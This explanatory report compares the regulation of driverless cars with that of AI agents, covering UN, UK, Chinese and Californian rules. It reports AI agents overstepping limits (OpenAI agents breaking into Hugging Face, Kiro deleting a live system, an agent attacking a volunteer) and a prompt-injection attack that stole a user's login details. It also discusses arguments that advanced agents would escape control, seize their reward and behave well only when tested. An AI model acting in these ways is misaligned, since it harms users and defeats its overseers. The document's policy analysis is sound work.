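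A system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer has designed it to work. The domain can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For a robotaxi, it might be the streets of one city at any hour, except in snow. Regulators can limit their approval to those conditions or to narrower ones.

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop if the driver still does not respond. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams, and now allows up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request within about ten seconds, the car must stop. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated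 Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), from the law firm Covington, groups this regulation with driver assistance. Regulators usually class it as Level 3, which fits better because the driver may stop watching the road.

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved a regulation for systems that do all the driving under the conditions they are designed for, on any kind of road. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date, consistent with the notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the regulation would enter into force about a month after its approval, which was too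 early.

The regulation will bind the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals. The United States and China will have a parallel text that serves only as a template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the American road-safety regulator's request for comments, explains that each country then decides how much of it to put into national law. In May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety rule written for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech.

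Under the new rules, the manufacturer must submit a safety case to an authority, showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a data recorder in each vehicle, and a way to monitor performance on the road and report serious events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

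Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they compare their systems with a human driver. A company might build a statistical model of a good driver or list the things a good driver does. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better, so reviewers need to be able to recognise a weak comparison.

### British law: the vehicle offends and the firm answers for it

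The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers responsibility more fully than the UN rules. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorisation must specify the "locations and circumstances" in which the vehicle can do so, which makes something like the operational design domain a legal limit. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a firm of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

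The act sets the minimum standard at that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft safety principles, proposes to require no more than that. It argues that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this partly because British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, the same obstacle that aviation regulators met with software.

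A standard written for drivers partly treats the vehicle as an actor. Under the act, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something in self-driving mode that would be an offence if a person were in control. The test excludes any proof of this hypothetical person's state of mind, so running a red light counts, but an offence that requires proof of intent does not.

Penalties fall on the self-driving entity, not the vehicle. The transport secretary can order the entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate other road users or pay a fine, and can suspend the authorisation. A firm that gives the government false safety information commits a crime, as does any senior manager who connives in it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about. Boeing's handling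 of its simulator results shows why such an offence is useful.

The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge" under the act, commits no offence through how the vehicle drives itself. This immunity ends once the vehicle has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It doesn't cover illegal parking, unpaid tolls or being too drunk to drive. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the equipment to make the car drive itself outside its authorised locations.

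California reaches a similar result more directly. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

The British scheme's authorisation rules were not yet in force in June 2026. The UK government plans to introduce the necessary secondary legislation in the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. An interim permit for driverless taxis became available in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human. Evidence about how regulators cope with driverless cars therefore comes mainly from the United States.

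### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe fallback, so fallbacks need their own hazard analysis too.

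California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of leaving the dragging out of its first account of the crash. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, which later found that employees had tried to play officials the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging when the video failed to play properly.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road tests to find. It later agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

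### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has had fewer serious crashes, but regulators have struggled to get some of its cars' recurring driving faults corrected. Earlier in 2026 it recalled thousands of robotaxis after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the state's motor vehicle department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online registry, the department said that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

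Days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One involved closed freeway lanes, and the other involved cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet, though The Machine Record cites another report that counted 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a fix.

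School buses have been an equally persistent problem. Waymo finished updating its software by 17 November 2025 so that its cars would stop for buses with flashing lights, and filed a recall in December. A year later, the federal regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the update.

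A recall of automated vehicles is usually a software update, which can reach every car quickly but fail to fix the problem. California banned the cars from freeways, where the problems had occurred, and still allowed them on city streets. The state acted without waiting for an injury, and the ban could work even if the cause had not been correctly identified.

### What the safety figures cover

On average, Waymo's cars have a very good safety record. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The research found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures cover 127 million miles up to September 2025 and show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes. A separate study of insurance claims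 over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

Waymo collected the data behind all of these figures, including those in the insurance study. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check the counts. However, the regulator doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The department also warns that one company's results may not hold for others.

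Road deaths are too rare for firm conclusions about whether automated vehicles reduce them. The United States has roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the usual calculation a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after the period these figures cover. A fleet can therefore have an excellent injury record in one domain and still need to stop operating in another.

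### Why regulators could license driving

Regulators have licensed these cars without being able to interpret a neural network's weights. This is easier because driving is a bounded task. The UN experts could list in fine detail the situations a car has to handle. In May 2026, for example, they were discussing whether "other road user" should include animals, and whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Officials can also compare the cars with human drivers, because governments have decades of crash statistics and a mile driven is a roughly comparable unit for both.

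Reporting duties matter at least as much. California could not have acted against Cruise as it did without information about the crash, and the federal school-bus inquiry relies on incidents reported after the software update. Those duties work better on roads than they might elsewhere, because a car crash usually leaves witnesses and wreckage, whereas an AI agent may copy a customer list without anyone noticing.

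A general-purpose agent is much harder to measure than an automated vehicle. It has no obvious equivalent of a mile, since a thousand tasks could mean a thousand calendar entries or a thousand bank transfers. There is also no agreed record of how often a careful and competent office worker deletes the wrong files. A regulator could collect such figures for a narrow job, such as paying invoices, but would learn little from them about the same agent's work as a programmer.

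The greater difference is that a car can't widen its own domain. A robotaxi that strays into a closed lane has broken a limit but gained no new abilities. When the office agent finds a password and logs into a supplier's computers, it gains abilities that nobody assessed, and it might then write a program that gives it more.

The British rule on infractions would need changes too. It would achieve very little if applied word for word to hacking, because the main offences require knowledge or intent and the rule treats both as unprovable. A legislature would have to define the infraction by the unauthorised access itself and hold the agent's provider responsible.

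### Giving an agent a domain through permissions

One proposal is to make the "least privilege" that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a condition of approval, so that the agent's domain is imposed from outside. The authorisation would list the agent's accounts, tools and spending limits, much as the British act requires a list of locations and circumstances. For example, the office agent might have access to one mailbox, permission to pay existing suppliers up to €500, and a computer without an internet connection for running code. Separate software would hold the passwords and block anything not on the list. The provider would need new approval to add a tool and have to report each attempt by the agent to get past the limits.

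This would let a regulator count attempts to exceed the limits and treat them as near misses. A rising number would be a warning before any harm occurred. The regulator could also withdraw a single permission, as California did with freeway driving.

Limiting an agent to a list of permitted actions works best for narrow agents, but customers mostly want general ones. A list that includes "run code" and "use the internet" excludes very little. Even a short list can allow harm. For example, a forged email could lead the agent to send €500 to a fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's account. Customers may also grant extra permissions to save time. Under British law, a user who tampers with a car to use it outside its domain loses their immunity, but an agent's owner may only have to click "allow" to extend what the agent can do.

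The limits also have to hold when the agent tries to get past them. A permission list may have to withstand agents like the ones from OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face, whereas a robotaxi doesn't search for a way across its city boundary. The list works only if the software that enforces it works, and a capable agent may be better at finding flaws in that software than the people who wrote it.

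Those agents were still being trained and tested, and traffic law already covers automated vehicles at that stage. California requires a permit to test a driverless car on public roads, even without paying passengers, because other people use the same roads. AI laboratories generally do not need a permit to test an agent on the internet.

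## China's rules for AI as a service, and the risk of uncontrollability

China's main AI rules don't cover that kind of testing either. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act came into force, but they apply only to companies that offer a service to the public. Chinese officials address loss of control mostly in non-binding documents, whose warnings have become more specific each year.

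### What the provider of a public service must do

Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

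The provider is responsible for what its service generates, roughly as a publisher would be. It must uphold "Core Socialist Values", keep out prohibited content such as calls to overturn the socialist system, and take steps against discrimination. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, fix the problem by retraining the model or by similar means, and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, cutting them off if necessary.

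Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", such as a chatbot that millions of people use, must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the regulator. The filing follows rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, and includes the type of algorithm, what the service does and the provider's self-assessment. The 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* sets requirements for the security assessment, covering the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. Assessors therefore examine the model, but only because a service depends on it.

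Providers must also label generated images and video. Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service in serious cases and have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, China's basic law on network security, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI* reports. The AI clause they added created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. The higher maximum penalties described in Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* may matter more, because the 2023 measures rely partly on the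 Cybersecurity Law to punish providers. Linklaters adds that the regulator often interviews a company before imposing a formal penalty, giving it a chance to fix the problem.

These rules would cover the office agent if its maker sold it to the Chinese public, since it writes emails. But they mostly concern what it writes. If the agent found a password and logged into a supplier's computers, the duty to remove illegal content would hardly help, because a break-in isn't content. The duty to act against lawbreaking users doesn't fit well either if the user had only asked the agent to chase an unpaid invoice.

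China's incident reporting rules have the same limit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU requires companies to report "serious incidents", while China requires them to report illegal content.

### How the warnings about control changed

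The warnings about AI escaping human control come from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and has published a new version of its safety framework every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" as the last of its ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This list is more dramatic than the EU's definition of loss of control.

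A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical measures. It lists only one for uncontrollable AI, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. Those controls would not stop a model from copying itself out of a laboratory, though they might stop a faulty system in a power station.

Other parts of version 1.0 are more useful. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and requiring safeguards for them from the design stage onwards. It also wanted developers to be able to roll commercial products back to an earlier version, and users in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

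In Version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 kept the warning and added that sudden leaps in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded" and could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control" (translation quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang, 2025). TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

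TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that the level depends on where people use the AI, how many use it and how intelligent it is. So two agents doing the same office work could receive different levels if one were much more capable, which can't happen under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Sheehan and Singer find the system rather abstract, and TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt it.

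Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. This is a notable change from the 2024 version, which placed uncontrollable AI entirely in the future.

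The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained that agents had moved AI from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they do online can now affect the physical world.

None of the three versions of the framework is binding. The CAC described version 2.0 as a technical document of the standards committee in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But Wen pointed out that regulators can assess companies against the framework when supervising them, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

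TC260 can also turn parts of it into standards. Sheehan and Singer note that the committee published a draft plan for the standards needed four months after version 1.0, and they expect such guidance to become binding faster in China than in the United States. By October 2025, standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Labels are much easier to standardise than circuit breakers, and they also suit a government that wants to control what people read.

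### Rules for agents and artificial companions

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued China's first policy document specifically on AI agents. They divided an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users must keep the final say over what an agent does on its own, and agents must not exceed their authorisation.

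The office agent would break that last rule by using a password it had found, regardless of the agent's purpose, how its seller had described it or what the user intended. The three bodies want developers to enforce such limits with built-in rules and tools that detect, block and reverse an agent's improper behaviour. They also suggest exploring platforms that would register agents under a digital identity, with details of who developed them.

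The strictness of supervision still depends on how the AI is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and apply filing, testing and recall measures. For office work and entertainment, the document relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account could be subject to this lighter supervision because it does office work.

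Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the document as implementation guidelines. Much of the document sets out what ministries and industry should research, develop or standardise. It provides for filing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator would still need a legal basis elsewhere to punish a company. Even so, Chinese companies are unlikely to ignore a joint document from three powerful regulators.

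In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed agents' "behavioral loss-of-control" as a risk, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The official also cited the government's target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar products by 2027, so the government evidently doesn't see loss of control as a reason to delay.

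Technical standards for agents are at an earlier stage. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report mainly covers everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

China has hardly any standards for the most extreme risks. AI Safety in China reported that a standards body's guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents mention these risks only briefly. It also reported that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added tests for deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark. A benchmark can show that a model behaves badly, but it doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw the model.

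The rules on human-like AI companions have more legal force. Like the 2023 measures, they are ministerial rules that bind companies. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts them among three regulatory developments of July 2026, alongside others on agents and AI ethics. They regulate a service because of its possible effects on users. AI Safety in China reported in February that a draft aimed to prevent emotional dependence, manipulation and harm to minors, and the finished rules ban AI partners for minors.

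### What "controllable" can mean

Xi Jinping has called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and officials often repeat the phrase. The Chinese word for controllable, *kekong*, can refer to several things, only some of which involve an AI system escaping human control.

In the appendix to version 2.0, control means that people can overrule or stop a system, which is close to the EU's use of the word. In industrial policy, however, "indigenous controllability" means not depending on foreign technology. The May guidelines on agents, for example, promote domestic operating systems and open-source chips. A model that runs entirely on Chinese chips would be controllable in this sense even if nobody could shut it down.

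The opposite term, loss of control, is just as ambiguous. In version 1.0, TC260 uses it for systems such as self-driving cars that fail because of misuse or an outside attack. In version 2.0, the committee warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might get that knowledge from an AI model. Both dangers are serious, but in the second case the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

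In Chinese documents, "control" can also mean political control. Sheehan and Singer write that one of the Communist Party's fears is AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A chatbot that criticises the party could be beyond a censor's control even if it does exactly what its user asks. The number of times Chinese documents mention control is therefore a poor measure of concern about runaway AI.

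### Two readings of the official texts

Some analysts conclude that China takes loss of control seriously and is addressing it through policy before turning to law. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, writes that the principle added in version 2.0 must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sees a shift from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. Jiang, who quotes both, notes that the CAC published Wang's commentary on its website. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese institutions, list version 2.0, the AI Act and California's SB 53 as major policy frameworks that cover loss of control.

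Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 publishes the frameworks in English as well as Chinese, which could suggest that such passages are meant for foreigners. The authorities released that version at China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards.

The other reading, which the binding rules strongly support, is that "controllable" mainly means political and content control. Under the 2023 measures, a chatbot needs a security assessment if it could influence public opinion, and its provider must report illegal content. The measures impose no comparable duty based on whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulations, and don't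 expect that to change.

Political leaders have also been slower than experts to take up the subject. In late 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that experts were driving the discussion of extreme risks at a conference with close links to the CAC, while the official summaries of its main sessions did not address AI safety. State media have since mentioned loss of control after a study session of the top leadership, and *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the CAC itself had drawn attention to the risk.

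Content control explains the law in force well, but not the later frameworks. A censor has no particular need for warnings about self-copying AI, and existing rules already let regulators suspend a chatbot over its output. The desire to control content is also compatible with concern about uncontrollable AI, because a party that wants to control everything important has reason to fear a system that nobody controls. That concern therefore appears real, but it has so far had little effect on what the law requires.

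Economic priorities help to explain why. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while increasingly treating AI as a source of economic growth. Geopolitechs summarises China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way".

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts also think catastrophic scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. This argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for control without alignment, and the break-in at Hugging Face weakens both in the same way.

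### A dangerous model that nobody offers to the public

If a Chinese laboratory trained a model that could copy itself to outside servers, and kept it for its own research, the 2023 measures would not apply. They regulate training, including the legality of the data, but only for companies that provide a service to the public. TC260's proposal to register systems above a capability threshold could cover the model, but it isn't binding.

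Ethics review is the main exception. General rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require Chinese organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The AI ethics rules that Zhao describes add to these general rules. Binding rules could therefore apply to the laboratory's model before anyone outside the laboratory has used it.

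How much protection this gives depends on the reviewers, who for most projects sit on the organisation's own committee. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX is a reason not to rely on a company's employees to stop its most important project. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model in a laboratory would count as a decision system for a dangerous setting.

The EU has a similar gap, since the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a model or system goes on the market. But the Act's duties can begin when a provider supplies a model to other businesses, whereas the Chinese measures cover only what is offered to the public. A laboratory that licensed its model privately to three banks would probably have placed it on the market under EU law, but in China it could argue that it had offered nothing to the public. China's binding rules on generative AI therefore leave out more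 models than the EU's do, although ethics review may give Chinese authorities an earlier chance to intervene.

Some Chinese scholars want a law with a wider scope. Their 2024 proposal, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), has no legal force, but its first article covers the development of AI as well as its provision and use. Experts were still circulating draft AI laws in October 2026, according to Concordia AI. If the legislature adopted the proposal's scope, a laboratory could have legal duties for a model that had no users.

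## The case for regulating AI agents as agents

A law that covered development would still need a rule for deciding which systems to regulate. Under the AI Act, this mostly depends on what a system is for, and under China's binding rules, on whether a company offers it to the public. Some researchers would base the decision on how far the system acts on its own. Duties would then apply to the office agent because it can spend money and run code without anyone checking, regardless of what its seller's brochure left out.

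The most demanding version of this view comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. They want governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test, and they think developers should not build the most capable of them.

### Why some agents might be impossible to test

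The proposal is about "long-term planning agents", which Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained in a 2024 podcast interview with Jakub Kraus. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and rank them by how well it predicts they will serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long time.

Cohen argues that people threaten such an agent's future reward because they can switch it off or change how they reward it. If the agent could seize control of the reward signal and keep people away, it would collect more reward than it could by doing its job. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably try to escape human control if it had a way to succeed.

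A developer could test whether its own agent would do this by giving it a real chance to escape, but the agent might take it. The developer could instead stage a fake chance, such as an imitation of the internet, but that works only if the agent is fooled. An agent that sees through the trick has good reason to behave, because the developer will release it only if it passes. The developer therefore can't tell whether an agent that passes is safe or just recognised the test. Success with weaker agents doesn't solve this problem. Cohen imagines years of papers showing that the trick works, none of which would apply to the first agent that sees through it.

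Cohen would therefore ban long-term planning agents above a certain capability level until someone learns how to make them safe. Regulators would list the abilities an agent needs to escape, then estimate the computing power and training it would take to produce them. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, as would systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous.

### How well the premises hold

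The first premise is that advanced agents will pursue reward by any available means. Cohen assumes, among other things, that the agent can form theories about the world at least as well as people can, and that it doesn't rule out tampering with its own reward signal. He admits that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. A trained AI might also pursue something other than reward, as the agent that ignored the moved coin did. Such cases weaken the prediction that agents will seize their reward signals, but they are hardly reassuring, because the developer then doesn't know what the agent will pursue.

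In the interview, Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid", weak reinforcement learners that got most of their ability from imitating human text. That was a good reason to think his argument didn't yet apply to them, but it is less reassuring now that OpenAI has trained a model to be extremely persistent.

The second premise, that the agent gains by removing threats, depends on a long time horizon. Cohen has designed an agent without one. It works with a person in a sealed room, and its task ends when that person presses the button to open the door. Nothing that happens outside can earn it reward, so it has no reason to influence the outside world. According to the University of Maryland's notice of a later talk, Cohen thinks that such safer designs are unavoidably less capable, and that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. A ban could exempt these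 designs, but customers who want an agent to run a project for weeks would not buy them.

The third premise is that a capable agent will recognise when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that some models already do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that an agent might not need to recognise the test. It could behave well until a fixed date, by which time its developer would have released it.

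The best evidence that tests are still informative comes from Huang and colleagues, whose short, targeted tests predicted fairly well which models would fail in longer simulated cases. Many models plainly misbehave under test, so the tests do detect some problems. But the longer cases were simulations too. A model that recognised both kinds of test and behaved well in both would get a low risk score and a low failure rate, which would look like a successful prediction. The study therefore can't show whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour outside them.

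In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's computers while still in training and testing, which supports the claim that testing can be dangerous. METR, which evaluates AI models, had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use.

Supporters of safety cases can partly avoid the dilemma by testing the controls around the agent instead of its intentions. Cohen's ban is meant for agents that could defeat those controls, so in practice the two sides disagree about how to tell when an agent could do so.

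Banning a system because nobody can test it rests on a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. Cohen accepts that a ban would catch some harmless systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would count it as an extraordinary measure, because it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. The weakest part of the proposal is the limit on computing power. Cohen suggested that the safe level might be 10 to the power of "20 something" operations, or perhaps "30 something", which differ by a factor of about ten billion.

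### What the law on human agents can teach

Noam Kolt, a co-author of the Science article, has also developed a programme for governing AI agents that companies already sell. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. People who hire a broker or a lawyer rely on someone who knows more than they do and may have other interests. Courts have built up a body of law to deal with this problem.

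Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for approval or whether it may pass work to others. A human agent generally needs the client's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency, but an AI agent might create several just by calling copies of itself.

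The usual ways of keeping human agents honest work badly on AI. Bonuses and fines influence only an agent that values money. A developer could build an AI agent that values money, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. The threat of losing its freedom would deter an agent only if it valued that freedom, which would also give it a reason to resist shutdown. People can't easily monitor an agent that works faster than they can read, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems can fail in the same ways as the systems they monitor.

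Kolt therefore puts the burden on people and companies. Responsibility would depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to repair it. Kolt also doubts that the law should limit liability to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. Dropping that limit would be a major change, because it would remove one of a developer's best defences in a negligence case. It could also make developers liable for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, so it needs a stronger justification than unpredictability alone.

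### Identifiers, registers and permissions

Courts can hold a company responsible for an AI agent's actions only if someone can trace those actions to the company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tools for this: identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two incidents that show where these tools would help. In February 2026, an agent using the OpenClaw software wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. With an identifier linked to the agent's owner, the volunteer would have known whom to hold responsible. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage in the company's cloud service. A limit on what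 Kiro could delete would have helped there, but an identifier would not, because Amazon already knew whose agent it was.

Later proposals add such limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a verifiable chain of authority that lets a company dealing with an agent check who authorised it and under what conditions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every AI system to an identified legal person. Software would then check each regulated action against the agent's permissions and block it if necessary.

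*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring agents to disclose whom they act for and why. In return, people would ordinarily have the right to use websites through their agents, and a website that restricted agents would have to point to actual or reasonably expected harm.

For the office agent, the permission check matters most, because it could block the use of a found password if every connection passed through it. An identifier would help little, because an agent using an employee's password looks like the employee. Identifiers help trace agents whose owners follow the rules, but an escaped agent could operate without one.

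Even a registered agent acting within its permissions can do harm. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an attack that could have worked on such an agent. An attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent browsing the page for a user followed them and sent the user's login details to an outside server.

Some proposals would also make duties stricter as autonomy increases. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* would base regulation on how extensively an agent operates by itself rather than on the computing power used to train it. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, suggest a "traffic light" system, in which riskier tasks need more authorisation, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under this approach, the office agent might be free to pay a regular supplier but need approval to sign a lease.

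### What California and New York require

California has written loss of control into law without regulating agents as a class. The legislature's findings in SB 53, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), include "loss of control" among the catastrophic risks of large models. The act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

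Under the act's definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" counts only if it could contribute to large-scale harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving such evasion, or other conduct on a short list, will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum lists evasion beside mass casualties, which suggests that either is enough.

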